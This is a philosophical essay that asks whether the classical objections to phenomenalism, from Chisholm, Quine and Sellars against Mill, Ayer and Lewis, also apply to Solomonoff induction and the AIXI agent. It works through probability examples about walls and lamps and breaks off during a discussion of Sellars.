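# Do the classical objections to phenomenalism apply to AI agents that predict percepts?

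## Phenomenalism and agents that predict percepts

Phenomenalism is the view that physical things, or statements about them, reduce to actual and possible experiences. A phenomenalist takes a table to be a pattern in what people see and feel, and in what they would see and feel if they went to look, and denies that anything beyond this pattern produces it. John Stuart Mill gave the view its best-known formulation in 1865. Many English-speaking philosophers held it in the first half of the twentieth century, but most of them abandoned it around the middle of the century after a series of objections.

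The theory of artificial intelligence contains a similar picture. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, predicts a stream of data by weighing every computer program that might have produced it. Marcus Hutter later added a rule for choosing actions to define AIXI, an idealized agent. AIXI learns from percepts, which are the units of its input, and its only evidence for or against a hypothesis is how well the hypothesis predicts them. If phenomenalism is a mistake, these agents may share it. Whether they do depends on which of phenomenalism's several claims the objections refuted.

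### Mill, Ayer and Lewis

A straight stick half under water looks bent. Something bent seems to be present, and since the stick is straight, some philosophers concluded that the bent thing must be something else. They called such things sense-data, meaning what is immediately given in experience, such as a red patch, whether or not a red thing is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* describes the standard account, on which sense-data are private, non-physical entities that really have the qualities a person experiences. Many philosophers deny that sense-data exist and say that the person merely seems to see something bent. A phenomenalist can accept this, since the view needs only a way to describe experience without mentioning physical objects.

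George Berkeley had argued in 1710 that physical objects are collections of ideas in minds. To explain how furniture continues to exist in an empty room, he said that God perceives whatever people do not. Mill explained this without God by defining matter as the "permanent possibility of sensation", since a possibility can persist while nobody is looking. For example, he believed that Calcutta existed although he was not perceiving it, and that it would still exist if every inhabitant suddenly left or died. He concluded that this belief meant only that if someone carried him to the bank of the Hooghly, he would have the sensations that lead people to say Calcutta is there. "Possible" here has to mean that the sensations would in fact occur in the right circumstances, not just that they are conceivable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "obtainable" would be a clearer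 word.

Mill knew that most people think they believe in something more than this. He thought that because events within experience have causes, people fall into the habit of supposing that experience as a whole has a cause outside it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and matter*, Mill accepted that people have this tendency but rejected the inference, because its conclusion goes beyond all possible data. He also thought life would go on just as it does now without the extra belief, since people who step aside to avoid a post need only expect the bump.

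An argument that goes back to David Hume gives this some support. On this argument, a person can learn that one thing causes another only by experiencing both. Nobody has ever experienced an external cause of experience apart from experience, so nobody can justifiably infer one. But people clearly do know about trees and rocks, so this knowledge must be about experience and the order in it. Realists usually reject the first step. They reply that we can infer a cause nobody has observed if it explains the order in experience better than any rival does.

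A. J. Ayer turned Mill's view into a thesis about language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, he held in his early work that statements about material objects can be translated into statements about actual and possible "sense-contents", his term at the time for sense-data. By 1947, when his paper *Phenomenalism* first appeared (Ayer 1972), the usual formula was that physical objects are "logical constructions out of sense-data". The average taxpayer is also a logical construction, since any statement about the average taxpayer can be translated into a longer statement about taxpayers, without assuming that the average taxpayer is an additional person. Ayer insisted that calling tables logical constructions is a claim about how sentences containing the word "table" work, and does not mean that tables are fictitious.

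In C. I. Lewis's version of these translations, a statement about an object entails, and follows from, an indefinitely large set of conditionals about experience. Each has the form "given a certain sensory cue, if one had the experience of performing a certain act, a certain further experience would follow, or would probably follow." To take what one sees for a table rather than a hallucination is to expect that reaching out would bring a feeling of hardness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* stresses two consequences. Such conditionals can be true even if nobody ever carries out the test, so Lewis denied that the truth of a statement about a table depends on any mind. And since the conditionals concern the results of acting, Lewis held that only an active being can have knowledge.

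### Meaning, existence and evidence

Three claims run through all this, and a person can accept one without the others.

The translation thesis holds that each physical statement means the same as some set of statements about experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objects of Perception* treats this as the classical form of phenomenalism. The thesis is demanding because the finished translation cannot mention anything physical. "If I opened the drawer I would see a paper clip" is only a first step, since the drawer is also a physical object. The phenomenalist still has to replace the reference to opening the drawer with a description of the sequence of sensations that goes with opening it.

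Phenomenalism can also be a claim about what exists. Skorupski (2006), in *Mill, phenomenalism, and the self*, describes it as the view that sensations are the basic constituents of reality and that the external world is constructed out of them. Realists and phenomenalists disagree about whether anything grounds the conditionals. Sugar would dissolve in coffee because of its chemical structure, and a realist thinks the paper-clip conditional has a ground of the same sort, namely a paper clip. For the phenomenalist, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the conditional has no ground and is a brute regularity with no further explanation.

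The claim about evidence is more modest: all the evidence anyone has about the physical world consists of experience. John Locke is a standard example of a philosopher who accepted this claim but nothing stronger. He took experience to be evidence for a world of independent objects that cause it. Ayer came to a similar view. From 1947 he no longer held that any set of statements about experience could entail a statement about a physical object, but he still held that experience justifies statements about physical objects. His 1973 theory has a primary system of experienced qualities, whose particular instances he called "percepts", and a secondary, theoretical system in which people posit physical objects based on patterns in the primary one.

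Someone can also accept either the translation thesis or the claim about what exists without accepting the other. Ayer for a time regarded talk of sense-data as just another way to report facts that we could report equally well by talking about tables, which leaves open what the world is made of. Conversely, someone might hold that only experience exists but that ordinary people mean more than this when they speak of tables, in which case much of what they say is false.

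Ayer's verification principle, on its strong reading, is a theory of meaning that ties meaning to evidence: a sentence gets its meaning from the way one would verify it. If all verification ends in experience, then all factual meaning does too. Even Ayer could not apply this to all evidence. Blood on Jack's jacket is evidence that Jack is the murderer, but it is not part of what "Jack is the murderer" means. So Ayer had to separate the evidence that enters into a sentence's meaning from the evidence that does not, and in doing so he conceded that meaning and evidence are different.

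Lewis saw fewer fallback positions than Ayer did. In 1948 he considered the suggestion that a statement about an object has no consequences for experience without further premises about physical conditions, such as the lighting. If that were right, he wrote, his kind of empiricism would be indefensible and only scepticism would remain. Ayer's later career is some evidence that Lewis was too pessimistic, though one can fairly ask how experience can support a theory about objects if no experience follows from the theory alone. Solomonoff's method gives a definite answer, since its hypotheses are programs and what follows from a program is its output.

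### Solomonoff induction

Suppose a learner receives binary digits one at a time and must give a probability for the next one. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that one can recast any problem of inductive inference, such as predicting tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven, as a problem of continuing a sequence.

The hypotheses are programs for a universal machine, which is a computer that can imitate any other computer. It reads the program from one tape and writes digits on another, and it cannot go back to change what it has written. The Solomonoff prior gives a finite string x the weight

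M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (A program counts only up to the last bit that the machine has to read in order to print x, so padding at the end adds nothing.) The factor 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. Roughly, then, M(x) is the chance that a machine running on random input would print x. Short programs contribute much more than long ones, in the spirit of Ockham's razor, but every program that fits the data contributes something. Rathmanner and Hutter trace that second feature to Epicurus, who advised against throwing away any theory consistent with the observations.

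Given x, the learner calculates the probability that the next digit is 0 by dividing the weight M(x0) by the weight M(x), with a correction for programs that print x and then nothing more.

A toy case with two programs shows the mechanism. One is 10 bits long and prints 0101 over and over. The other is 14 bits long and prints the same first eight digits, 01010101, then only 1s. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−14), so the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of the shorter program. The first eight digits of data don't change these odds, because both programs fit them. For the ninth digit, the shorter program predicts 0 and the longer one predicts 1, so the learner gives 0 a probability of 16/17, or about 94 per cent. Whichever program predicts wrongly is eliminated, so if the digit is 1, the 14-bit program gets all the weight despite its poor starting odds. This is Bayesian updating in the special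 case where each hypothesis predicts with certainty, so a wrong prediction reduces a program's weight to zero and the survivors keep their relative weights.

If the learner considers every program, no finite amount of data will narrow them down to one. After a ninth digit of 0, for example, one remaining program prints nine alternating digits and then only 1s, and another prints a hundred alternating digits before switching to 1s. Program lengths also depend on the choice of universal machine. A contrived machine could make the 14-bit program the shorter of the two, and a learner using that machine would make the opposite prediction. The choice can change the weights only by a bounded factor, so enough data will outweigh it, but it can matter a good deal early on.

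*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a general guarantee for a Bayesian mixture, which is a weighted average of many hypotheses. If the data come from any source whose probabilities a computer could calculate, then with probability 1 the predictions of a mixture over all such sources converge to the true ones. The learner needs no advance information about which source it faces, and the source may be partly random. The learner's total loss is also bounded at every stage. Its loss on each digit is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the digit that came up, so lower totals are better. In the example, if the 10-bit program is correct, M gives every stretch of the program's output a weight of at least 2^(−10), so the learner's total loss never exceeds 10 bits, however long the data continue.

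The guarantee holds only if the source is computable, which Sterkenburg treats as a real assumption about nature and one that is hard to assess. No computer could carry out Solomonoff induction, as shown by an argument that Hilary Putnam first made against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and then writing down a digit to which it gave no more than one half. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, yet the predictor never settles on the right answers. So no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem because it is uncomputable, and researchers treat it as an ideal that practical methods can at best approximate. People trying to understand why deep learning works have recently taken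 a new interest in it.

### AIXI

A Solomonoff predictor predicts its observations but takes no actions. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that optimal intelligence may be just optimal inductive inference combined with optimal decision making, and AIXI combines the two.

At each step t, the agent outputs an action a_t and then receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a numerical reward r_t. An environment, in this theory, is a rule that gives the probability of each percept sequence for each sequence of actions. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that read the actions as they come and output percepts in response. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, as before, and AIXI keeps it as long as it reproduces the percepts so far when given the actions so far.

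The surviving programs together give a probability P(e | h, a) for the next percept e, given the history h and a candidate action a. AIXI picks the action with the highest expected total reward up to some final step m. One can define that total backwards from the end:

V(h) = max over a of Σ P(e | h, a) · [r + V(hae)],

where the sum runs over the possible percepts e, r is the reward inside e, hae is the history after that action and percept, and V is zero once step m has passed. In words, the agent considers each action, weighs each percept that might follow, and assumes that it will go on choosing in the same way afterwards. If one short program predicts reward for pressing a lever and a longer one predicts reward for leaving it alone, and both fit the past, AIXI will lean towards pressing, though the sizes of the rewards matter as well as the odds. Since it contains Solomonoff's sum over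 programs, AIXI is uncomputable too.

### Where the resemblance lies

An AIXI environment looks very much like one of Lewis's sets of conditionals with probabilities added. Lewis's believer in a table has expectations about what would follow if they reached out or walked away. AIXI has a probability for every percept after every course of action, and its choices depend on nothing else. Mill remarked that life would go on unchanged without any further belief in matter, and for AIXI this is close to a theorem. Rathmanner and Hutter hold much the same view of prediction in general. They write that from a purely utilitarian point of view, "only the predictions and not the models themselves are of importance".

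Percepts differ from sense-data, however. A sense-datum can be red or bent and is private to the person who has it, whereas a percept is a string of digits that an engineer could copy to a file, and the mathematics does not require that receiving one feel like anything. Philosophers used to ask whether sense-data go on existing unperceived, or whether people can misperceive them, and made no progress, but these questions do not arise for digits. Hutter (2010) acknowledges only one philosophical presupposition in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, which is that one can tell without controversy whether two finite binary strings are the same.

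That paper contains the most phenomenalist-sounding statement in this literature. Hutter assumes that an observer's experience of the world is a single binary sequence that grows with time. This is literally true of a robot with a video camera. For a human being, he suggests, the signals in the optic and other sensory nerves could serve as the data stream. He calls the resulting theory of knowledge "spartan", because a bit string is the only observation and "all higher ontologies are constructed from it ...".

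The claim about evidence is thus true of these agents by design, because only percepts can change the weight of a program. Hutter's word "imagination" sounds like Mill's stronger claim about what exists. But the formula for M(x) contains no such claim, and Hutter is not consistent about it, since in the same paper he aims to separate the observer's subjective experience from "the objectively existing universe or multiverse". His hypotheses there start with a program that computes an entire universe, most of which no camera will ever record, and then extract the observer's string of digits from it. Mill's and Ayer's analyses of a table include nothing like this computed universe.

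## The objections to translating physical statements into statements about experience

In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers argued that the translation thesis is false, because nobody can say what "there is a table in the library" means by describing experience alone. They started from the fact that how a thing looks or feels depends on the thing, the lighting, the observer's body and anything in the way.

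### Lewis's conditionals

Lewis's version of the translation makes the best test case, because he anticipated some of the trouble. In symbols, his conditionals run from a sensory cue C and an experience of acting A to an expected experience E:

(C & A) → (h)E,

where (h) means "in all probability". One of his examples is the statement "a sheet of paper lies before me". Part of what it means, he thought, is that if I seemed to feel paper with my fingers, and seemed to pick it up and tear it, then I would probably seem to see or feel torn paper. The word "seem" keeps physical things out of the translation, since a person can seem to tear paper in a dream.

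The arrow inside each conditional stands for what Lewis called a "real connection", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as a regularity that people learn by induction. The statement about the paper entails the conditionals, which is a much tighter link. Without the word "probably", one failed test would therefore prove that there was no paper, and people don't treat a single odd experience that way.

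### Chisholm's argument from perceptual relativity

Roderick Chisholm worked with Lewis as a doctoral student at Harvard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm*. His 1948 paper "The Problem of Empiricism" argues that statements about physical things entail nothing about experience. To illustrate the argument, let P be "this wall is red" and R be "I will sense red when I look at it".

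1. Suppose that P entails R.
2. Then P together with any further statement S also entails R, because adding a premise to a valid argument never makes it invalid.
3. Let S be "the only light on this wall is blue, and red things look black to me in blue light". S is consistent with P, and P and S together entail that R is false.
4. So P and S together entail both R and its denial. Two statements that could both be true cannot do that.
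5. So P does not entail R.

Lewis's conditionals are more complicated than R, but the same steps apply to them. "There is a doorknob in front of me" should entail that if I seemed to see a doorknob and seemed to reach out and grasp it, I would probably seem to feel something hard and round. But if my fingertips were permanently numb, I would probably feel nothing, even though the doorknob would still be there.

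Making the cue more detailed does not protect the conditional, because a critic can choose a different S. Lewis wanted the cue to include the appearance of daylight and the feeling of being clear-headed. But suppose, for example, that the room looks sunlit while a hidden lamp throws blue light on the wall alone. Or suppose I feel perfectly clear-headed as I walk towards the table, and go blind just before I would have seen it. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the table drops through a trap door and comes back after the visitor leaves.

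This argument gives a method for constructing counterexamples, but it doesn't prove that every possible conditional has one. A phenomenalist could defeat it by producing a single conditional about experience that follows from a statement about a table no matter what else is true. Such a conditional is hard to find, because any experience of a table depends on a chain of events that runs through the observer's nerves, and something can break that chain without changing the table.

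### What "probably" can and cannot do

Lewis replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophy*, in *Professor Chisholm and empiricism* (1948). He said that Chisholm had misunderstood the word "probably". The rule in step 2 holds for entailment but not for probability. An experience can be probable given the doorknob, and improbable given the doorknob and numb fingertips, without contradiction.

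Lewis was right about this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are a thousand rooms, half with red walls and half with white. Most have white lamps, but a few have red or blue ones. The last column gives the percept, which is how the wall looks to a person or the colour a camera records.

| Wall | Lamp | Number of rooms | Percept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | White | 450 | Red |
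| Red | Red | 10 | Red |
| Red | Blue | 40 | Black |
| White | White | 450 | White |
| White | Red | 10 | Red |
| White | Blue | 40 | Blue |

Of the 500 rooms with red walls, 460 give a red percept, so the probability of a red percept given a red wall is 92 per cent. Given a red wall and a blue lamp, it is zero. The two figures are consistent because each is a proportion, and a selection from the rows with red walls can have a different proportion from the full set. If a red wall entailed a red percept, every row with a red wall would end in "red", and so would every row in any selection from them, which is why an entailment still holds when premises are added.

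But adding "probably" does not yet rescue the translation. Suppose the owner of the building replaces 360 of the white lamps in the red-walled rooms with blue ones. Only 100 of the 500 red walls now look red, so the probability falls to 20 per cent, although neither the colour of the walls nor the meaning of "red" has changed. "Red would probably appear" therefore follows from "the wall is red" only when combined with a physical fact about the lamps. The New World Encyclopedia makes the same objection with a red book and a blue bulb.

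Lewis could answer that his "probably" expresses a relation between statements, not how often things happen in some building. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that neither of two readings of this relation helps him. On one reading, people learn by induction that red walls probably look red. But they can learn this only if they already know which walls are red and what the lamps are like, and Lewis was trying to explain how anyone comes to know such things from experience alone. On the other reading, it is a truth of logic that one statement supports another to a certain degree. But a truth of logic follows from every statement, including both "the wall is white" and "the wall is red", so it cannot distinguish their meanings.

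Roderick Firth, who belonged to the tradition that Chisholm was attacking, wrote about the same problem in "Radical Empiricism and Perceptual Relativity" (1950). A defender of that tradition could also reply by questioning step 2 of Chisholm's argument. "The wall is red" may have one meaning in terms of experience when it stands alone and a different one when somebody adds "and the lamp is blue". In that case the P in "P and S" is not the statement that entailed R, and no contradiction follows. This reply is consistent, but it has an odd result. People who discover that a lamp is blue usually think they can still believe exactly what they believed before about the wall. The reply implies that they can't, because the old belief has changed its meaning.

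Chisholm's argument therefore refutes the translation thesis in the form that Lewis gave it, on which each physical statement entails statements about experience. It does not show that experience is poor evidence. In the original thousand rooms, 470 give a red percept and 460 of those have red walls, so seeing red raises the probability of a red wall from 50 per cent to about 98. In *The Myth of the Given* (1964), Chisholm defended the claim that appearances are part of the foundation of knowledge and rejected only the "phenomenalistic version", on which they are the whole foundation. The argument also does not show that anything exists apart from actual and possible experiences, since it concerns only which statements entail which others.

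### Physical terms in the conditions

The obvious repair is to add the missing conditions to the translation, but this introduces more physical statements to translate. The repaired conditional would be "if the lamp were white and my eyes were working normally, I would see red." It mentions both the thing and the conditions of observation, which Chisholm described as "working jointly" to determine what appears (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Lamps and eyes are physical things, so the phenomenalist also has to translate "the lamp is white" into statements about experience, and those will need conditions of their own.

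Adding the conditions to the physical statement does not help the phenomenalist. "There is a doorknob in front of me and I am not paralysed" contains a second physical claim, about a body, which must also be translated into statements about experience. The New World Encyclopedia concludes that the additions would never end.

"If you went to the library, you would see a table" has the same fault as the conditional about the paper clip in the drawer, because it mentions a building. Ayer suggested describing the place by its appearance: given sense-data like those of the inside of the library, sense-data like those of a table are obtainable. This also deals with some of the other conditions, because anyone having visual experiences of a room must have enough light to see a table. But the description still uses the word "library", which makes it somewhat circular. Phenomenalists blamed ordinary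 language, which people developed for talking about physical things. They said that in principle they could invent a vocabulary for experience alone, but nobody did so in any detail.

Even a full description of the view inside a library would not specify which library contains the table, because two libraries can look the same inside. A phenomenalist can appeal to a sensory route, the series of overlapping experiences a person would have on the way to a place. But many routes lead to any library, and the right one depends on where the person starts. To specify the starting point, the phenomenalist needs an earlier route, whose own starting point must then be specified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people understand "there are penguins at the South Pole" with no idea of what they would see on the journey. To capture the statement's meaning, having the experiences on the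 route would also have to guarantee that the person had reached the place. It is hard to see how any series of experiences could do that, since a good enough simulation could reproduce the series somewhere else.

The demand that the finished translation contain nothing physical fails here. The case against it is less conclusive than Chisholm's argument, because it rests on the failure of each attempt so far and the suspicion that the next will fail in the same way. The objection does not apply to a weaker project, which explains what it takes to check for a table by mentioning experiences alongside rooms, lamps and eyes. Such explanations are often informative, but they don't reduce the physical to anything else. A person who claims only that experience is evidence can also use existing beliefs about lamps to interpret what they see, as everyone does in practice.

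### No finite list of experiences

Even if the phenomenalist could state the conditions without physical terms, translating "there is a dish on the table" would take far too many conditionals for anyone to write out. The dish looks round from above and elliptical from the side, looks different again in candlelight, and feels cold or warm depending on how warm the hand is. On the sense-datum theory, each different appearance is a different sense-datum, and the translation has to include them all. Some writers have called the number of conditionals infinite. That may be an exaggeration, since a very small change of position need not change how the dish looks.

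A short list of experiences also fails because all of them can occur when there is no book. Red, rectangular, book-like sense-data may be present when a box made to look like a book is on the table. Trying to open it would usually show whether it is a book, but a better imitation might open too. For any finite set of experiences, there seems to be some arrangement of the world that would produce them without a book.

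Lewis accepted this. His set of conditionals was indefinitely large, and he said no number of successful tests makes a statement about a physical object theoretically certain. But he thought a few successful tests could make it practically certain, if they would probably have failed had the statement been false. Suppose a real book passes every test and an imitation passes one test in ten, whatever happened in earlier tests. If the odds start even, one success makes them 10 to 1 in favour of a real book, or about 91 per cent. A second makes them 100 to 1, or about 99 per cent, and a third makes them 1,000 to 1. Each success raises the probability by less than the one before, as Lewis noticed, and the probability never reaches 100 per cent.

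This is a good account of how people come to know that something is a book, but it is less clear that it explains what "book" means. An infinite set is not a problem in itself, since mathematicians define infinite sets by giving a rule, such as "every even number". So phenomenalists could reasonably say that they need only supply the pattern of the translation and a few examples.

The reader then needs a rule for continuing, and the only known rule for the dish uses physical facts about its shape, the observer's position and the direction of the light. To replace these facts, the phenomenalist would have to find a rule within experience itself, but Wilfrid Sellars argued that experience on its own does not contain the necessary regularities. Until somebody states such a rule, nobody can check whether the translation has left something out, either. For example, two people can see the same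 table at once, while sense-data are private, and some critics thought that no pattern of private experiences, however long, would amount to one public thing.

The length of the list therefore rules out a finite translation, so a person could not conclusively verify a statement about a book by completing the tests. Lewis's translation is infinite, so the length of the list does not rule it out. The missing rule is the more serious difficulty for him, and it arises from the problem with the lamps and the eyes.

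### Quine's holism

"The wall is red" does not by itself imply any experience, but "The wall is red, the lamp is white and my eyes are working" comes much closer to implying one. Perhaps Lewis and his critics were looking for meaning in units that were too small. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1951) attacked what he called reductionism, the belief that every meaningful statement is equivalent to one constructed from terms for immediate experience. He agreed that translating whole statements was more reasonable than defining one word at a time, as earlier empiricists had tried to do, but he thought that a single statement was still too small a unit. He wrote that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science", a phrase that Verhaegh discusses in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*.

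Quine argued that a person can hold on to any statement, whatever happens, by changing enough of the others. Suppose I believe that the wall is red, that the lamp is white and that my eyes are normal, and the wall looks black. At least one of my beliefs must be false, but I cannot work out which by logic alone. I could give up the belief that the wall is red, or I could keep it and blame the lamp. Quine extended the argument to logic, because we need rules of logic to draw consequences from our beliefs. Lewis agreed that people might one day adopt a different logic, but he denied that experience could make a principle of logic less probable. The case against translation does not depend on which of them was right about logic.

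In 1969 Quine applied this view to Chisholm's problem, writing that individual statements about physical things have "no fund of experiential implications to call their own". Chisholm had concluded that Lewis's empiricism fails, but Quine thought that empiricism is true of theories and that Lewis's mistake was to apply it to one statement at a time.

Lewis had an answer to the general idea, though not to this later use of it. He held that people do not test their beliefs as a single block, because an experience can count heavily against one belief and hardly at all against another. The thousand rooms illustrate this. Before looking, someone who knows the table gives the red wall a probability of 50 per cent and the white lamp 90 per cent. If the wall then looks black, the probability of a red wall rises to 100 per cent and that of a white lamp falls to zero, because only the 40 rooms with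 a red wall and a blue lamp produce that percept. The probabilities therefore determine which belief to give up, which logic alone could not do.

This corrects any version of holism that makes the choice of what to revise arbitrary. But the person used the whole table to get those answers. With different rows, or an extra row for people with faulty eyes, the same black percept would have affected the belief about the wall differently. An experience can support one particular statement, but only given other statements, and that dependence is enough to rule out translating the statement on its own.

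Quine later called his claim about the whole of science a "needlessly strong statement of holism". Most commentators think he retreated to a more moderate view, but Verhaegh argues that he never changed his mind. The dispute matters little here, because even if we only had to consider a wall, a lamp and a pair of eyes together, "the wall is red" would have no translation of its own.

Quine's argument refutes statement-by-statement translation. An entire theory of the world could still have consequences for experience, and Quine himself thought that we test such theories against experience. The argument also does not show that physical things are anything more than possible experiences.

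Some phenomenalists, such as Pelczar (2019) in *Defending Phenomenalism*, claim that physical things are potentials for experience without claiming that statements about them mean the same as statements about experience. Similarly, heat is the motion of molecules, though people talked about heat for centuries without meaning anything about molecules. Pelczar also holds that a gold brick requires a potential for experiences of one that fit together with all the other experiences that could occur, so a potential to dream of a gold brick is not a gold brick.

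Pelczar tests the view on a world that has no trees, but in which a computer gives brains in vats all the experiences that people have in this world. Every experience that could occur here could also occur there, so he accepts that the facts about experience in this world do not entail that it contains trees. But the other world also has potentials for experience that this one presumably lacks, because somebody there could see the vats. He claims only that any world with exactly the same potentials as this one would have the same physical things. Chisholm's method of adding a fact while leaving the original statement true cannot work against this claim, because the claim does not apply to a world where the added fact changes the potentials.

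But the view then no longer explains what any particular physical statement means. Pelczar gives only a working definition of how experiences fit together: they fit in the way a person's waking experiences do and dreams do not. He also does not attempt a full reduction of things nobody can observe, such as elementary particles. On his account a table is still a potential for experience, but which potential it is depends on every other potential in the world.

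## The argument that programs escape these objections

Solomonoff's formula contains no sentences about walls or tables, so a Solomonoff predictor can run without anybody translating one. This suggests a short defence of agents like AIXI:

1. The classical objections refute the claim that physical statements are equivalent in meaning to statements about experience.
2. The prior, updating and predictions of a Solomonoff-style agent use no such equivalence.
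3. An objection to a claim does not count against a system that neither makes the claim nor needs it.
4. So the classical objections do not count against Solomonoff-style agents.

The numbered form is a reconstruction, although philosophers have stated some of its parts. *Factual phenomenalism* (1998) contains something close to premise 1. It argues that many philosophers took phenomenalism to imply translation and rashly abandoned the view when translation proved impossible. They were rash because a phenomenalist can make the weaker claim that physical facts supervene on sensory facts, meaning that the physical facts could not differ unless the sensory facts did too.

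*Imaginary Foundations* (Schwarz 2018) comes closest to premise 2. Schwarz designs a robot that learns from the signals of its sense organs, and holds that no logical or analytic connection links those signals to claims about the world. Schwarz notes that phenomenalism would follow if the connections were logical. The robot instead relies on the probability it had already assigned to each claim, conditional on receiving a given signal. But this robot is an ordinary Bayesian learner that starts with a set of claims about its surroundings, so the reconstruction, not Schwarz, extends the point to AIXI. The reconstruction also adds premise 3, which is a general rule about criticism.

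### Testing whole programs

Quine held that a single physical statement has no consequences for experience on its own, and the same is true of a single line of code. An instruction that sets a lamp to blue prints nothing until other instructions specify how the lamp, the wall and the camera interact. The agent compares only whole programs with its data and never needs a percept equivalent to "the lamp is blue", so premise 2 looks safe.

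When a program makes a wrong prediction, the agent doesn't have to find the faulty line. Some of the remaining programs describe the same wall as the failed program but a different lamp, and others describe the same lamp but a different wall. The agent's list also includes the rescues that Quine described, which save one belief by changing others. But a rescue that takes 20 extra bits of code starts with about a millionth of the weight it would have without them.

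Programs can also contain states that are not percepts. Suppose one of AIXI's hypotheses puts the agent at random in one of the thousand rooms with red or white walls and white, red or blue lamps. The agent can point its camera at the wall or at a white card, and it can press a switch that turns the lamp white. It first looks at the card and receives a blue percept, which leaves the 80 rooms with blue lamps. It then looks at the wall and receives a black percept, which leaves the 40 of those rooms that have red walls. The agent has never received a red percept, but the hypothesis stores the wall's colour and so gives a probability of 1 to a red percept if the agent presses the switch and looks at the wall again.

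Anyone who likes AIXI because its hypotheses seem to describe a world shouldn't rely too much on these hidden states, because AIXI's prior can also be defined without them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives two constructions of the prior, which agree up to a constant factor. One adds up the weights of programs. The other lists the environments themselves and gives the i-th environment a weight such as 1/(i(i+1)). In the second, each hypothesis is only a rule for the probabilities of percepts and has no hidden states, although someone still has to write the list by listing programs that approximate those probabilities. Premise 2 holds either way, since neither construction mentions a physical statement.

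### Lewis's conditionals and AIXI's environments

Written in that second way, an environment looks even more like one of Lewis's sets of conditionals. Where Lewis wrote (C & A) → (h)E, Wyeth and Hutter write

ν(e₁ … e_t ‖ a₁ … a_t)

for the probability that the environment ν produces the percepts e₁ to e_t when the agent takes the actions a₁ to a_t. The double bar separates what the environment supplies from what the agent supplies. To get the probability of the next percept alone, we divide by the same expression for the history up to the previous step:

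ν(e_t | history, a_t) = ν(e₁ … e_t ‖ a₁ … a_t) / ν(e₁ … e_{t−1} ‖ a₁ … a_{t−1}).

In the example, the probability of a blue percept from the card followed by a black one from the wall is 40/1,000. The probability of a blue percept from the card is 80/1,000. Dividing the first by the second gives one half, which is the probability that the wall will look black once the card has looked blue.

| | Lewis's conditional | AIXI's environment |
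|---|---|---|
| Condition | A sensory cue, such as seeming to see a doorknob | Every percept and action so far |
| Action | The experience of seeming to reach out | A symbol that the agent outputs |
| Result | A further experience | A percept, made up of an observation and a reward |
| Strength of the link | "In all probability" | A number |
| Connection with physical statements | A physical statement entails the conditional | None |

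The blue lamp was a problem for Lewis because a phenomenalist had to include it in the condition in physical terms. AIXI conditions its predictions on its whole history, which already contains any evidence about the lamp that has reached the agent. The probability of a black percept from the wall is 4 per cent with no history and 50 per cent after a blue percept from the card, without anyone adding "if the lamp is blue". An agent that never looks at the card will probably be surprised in a room with a blue lamp and a red wall, but 4 per cent was still the right probability given what it had received.

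AIXI also uses probability in place of entailment. Chisholm's argument depends on a physical statement entailing Lewis's conditionals, and AIXI has no counterpart to that entailment. The closest is the relation between a complete program and its output, since a program without randomness fixes every percept for every sequence of actions. But adding a blue lamp to such a program makes it a different program, and two programs can have different outputs without contradiction.

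Lewis and AIXI treat actions differently. Lewis's conditions contain the experience of acting, whereas AIXI's action is the symbol it sends, whatever its arm then does, and its hypotheses include programs in which the arm is broken. A more literal version of Lewis would put acts into the same stream as other experiences and predict them all together. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. They test its predictor on an environment that returns each action as the next percept, and prove that for some sequences of actions, chosen by an adversary, the predictor never fully learns this rule. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose those actions, and a rescaled version of the predictor does learn any environment without randomness. So AIXI gains something by treating its actions as given. Lewis could not do this, because he wanted only experience in his conditions.

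### Sellars on regularities in experience

Premise 1 is too broad, because one of the classical objections is not about meaning. Wilfrid Sellars argued in "Phenomenalism" (1963) that the phenomenalist needs lawful regularities among sense contents alone, and that there may not be any unless we assume something about the physical circumstances.

Suppose someone at home learns that when they seem to see the fireplace and seem to turn left, they then seem to see a bookcase. The regularity is real, but it depends on where the bookcase stands in that house, and it will fail when the person moves house. Sellars called such generalizations autobiographical. He also thought that people know which patterns in their past experience are worth generalizing from only because they already know a good deal about their bodies, their surroundings and how perception works. A phenomenalist who gives up every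 claim about meaning still faces this difficulty, because it concerns what anyone could learn by induction from experience.

Programs with hidden states answer much of this objection. Such a program can contain a floor plan and some general rules about how things look from different positions, and use them to calculate what the camera will record from anywhere in the house. It does not need a law that links one percept directly to the next. If the agent moves to a new house, the floor plan, which is the autobiographical part of the hypothesis, has to change, but the rules, which are the lawful part, can stay the same.

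Hidden states also account for interruptions in percepts. In *The Sense-Data Language and External World Skepticism*, Warren describes Hume's treatment of a series of impressions A, B, C, D, E that a person sometimes receives only as A, then a gap, then E. Hume thought the imagination fills the gap. If a fire burns down while a camera is off, a program that models the fire fills the gap by calculating the intermediate states without printing them.

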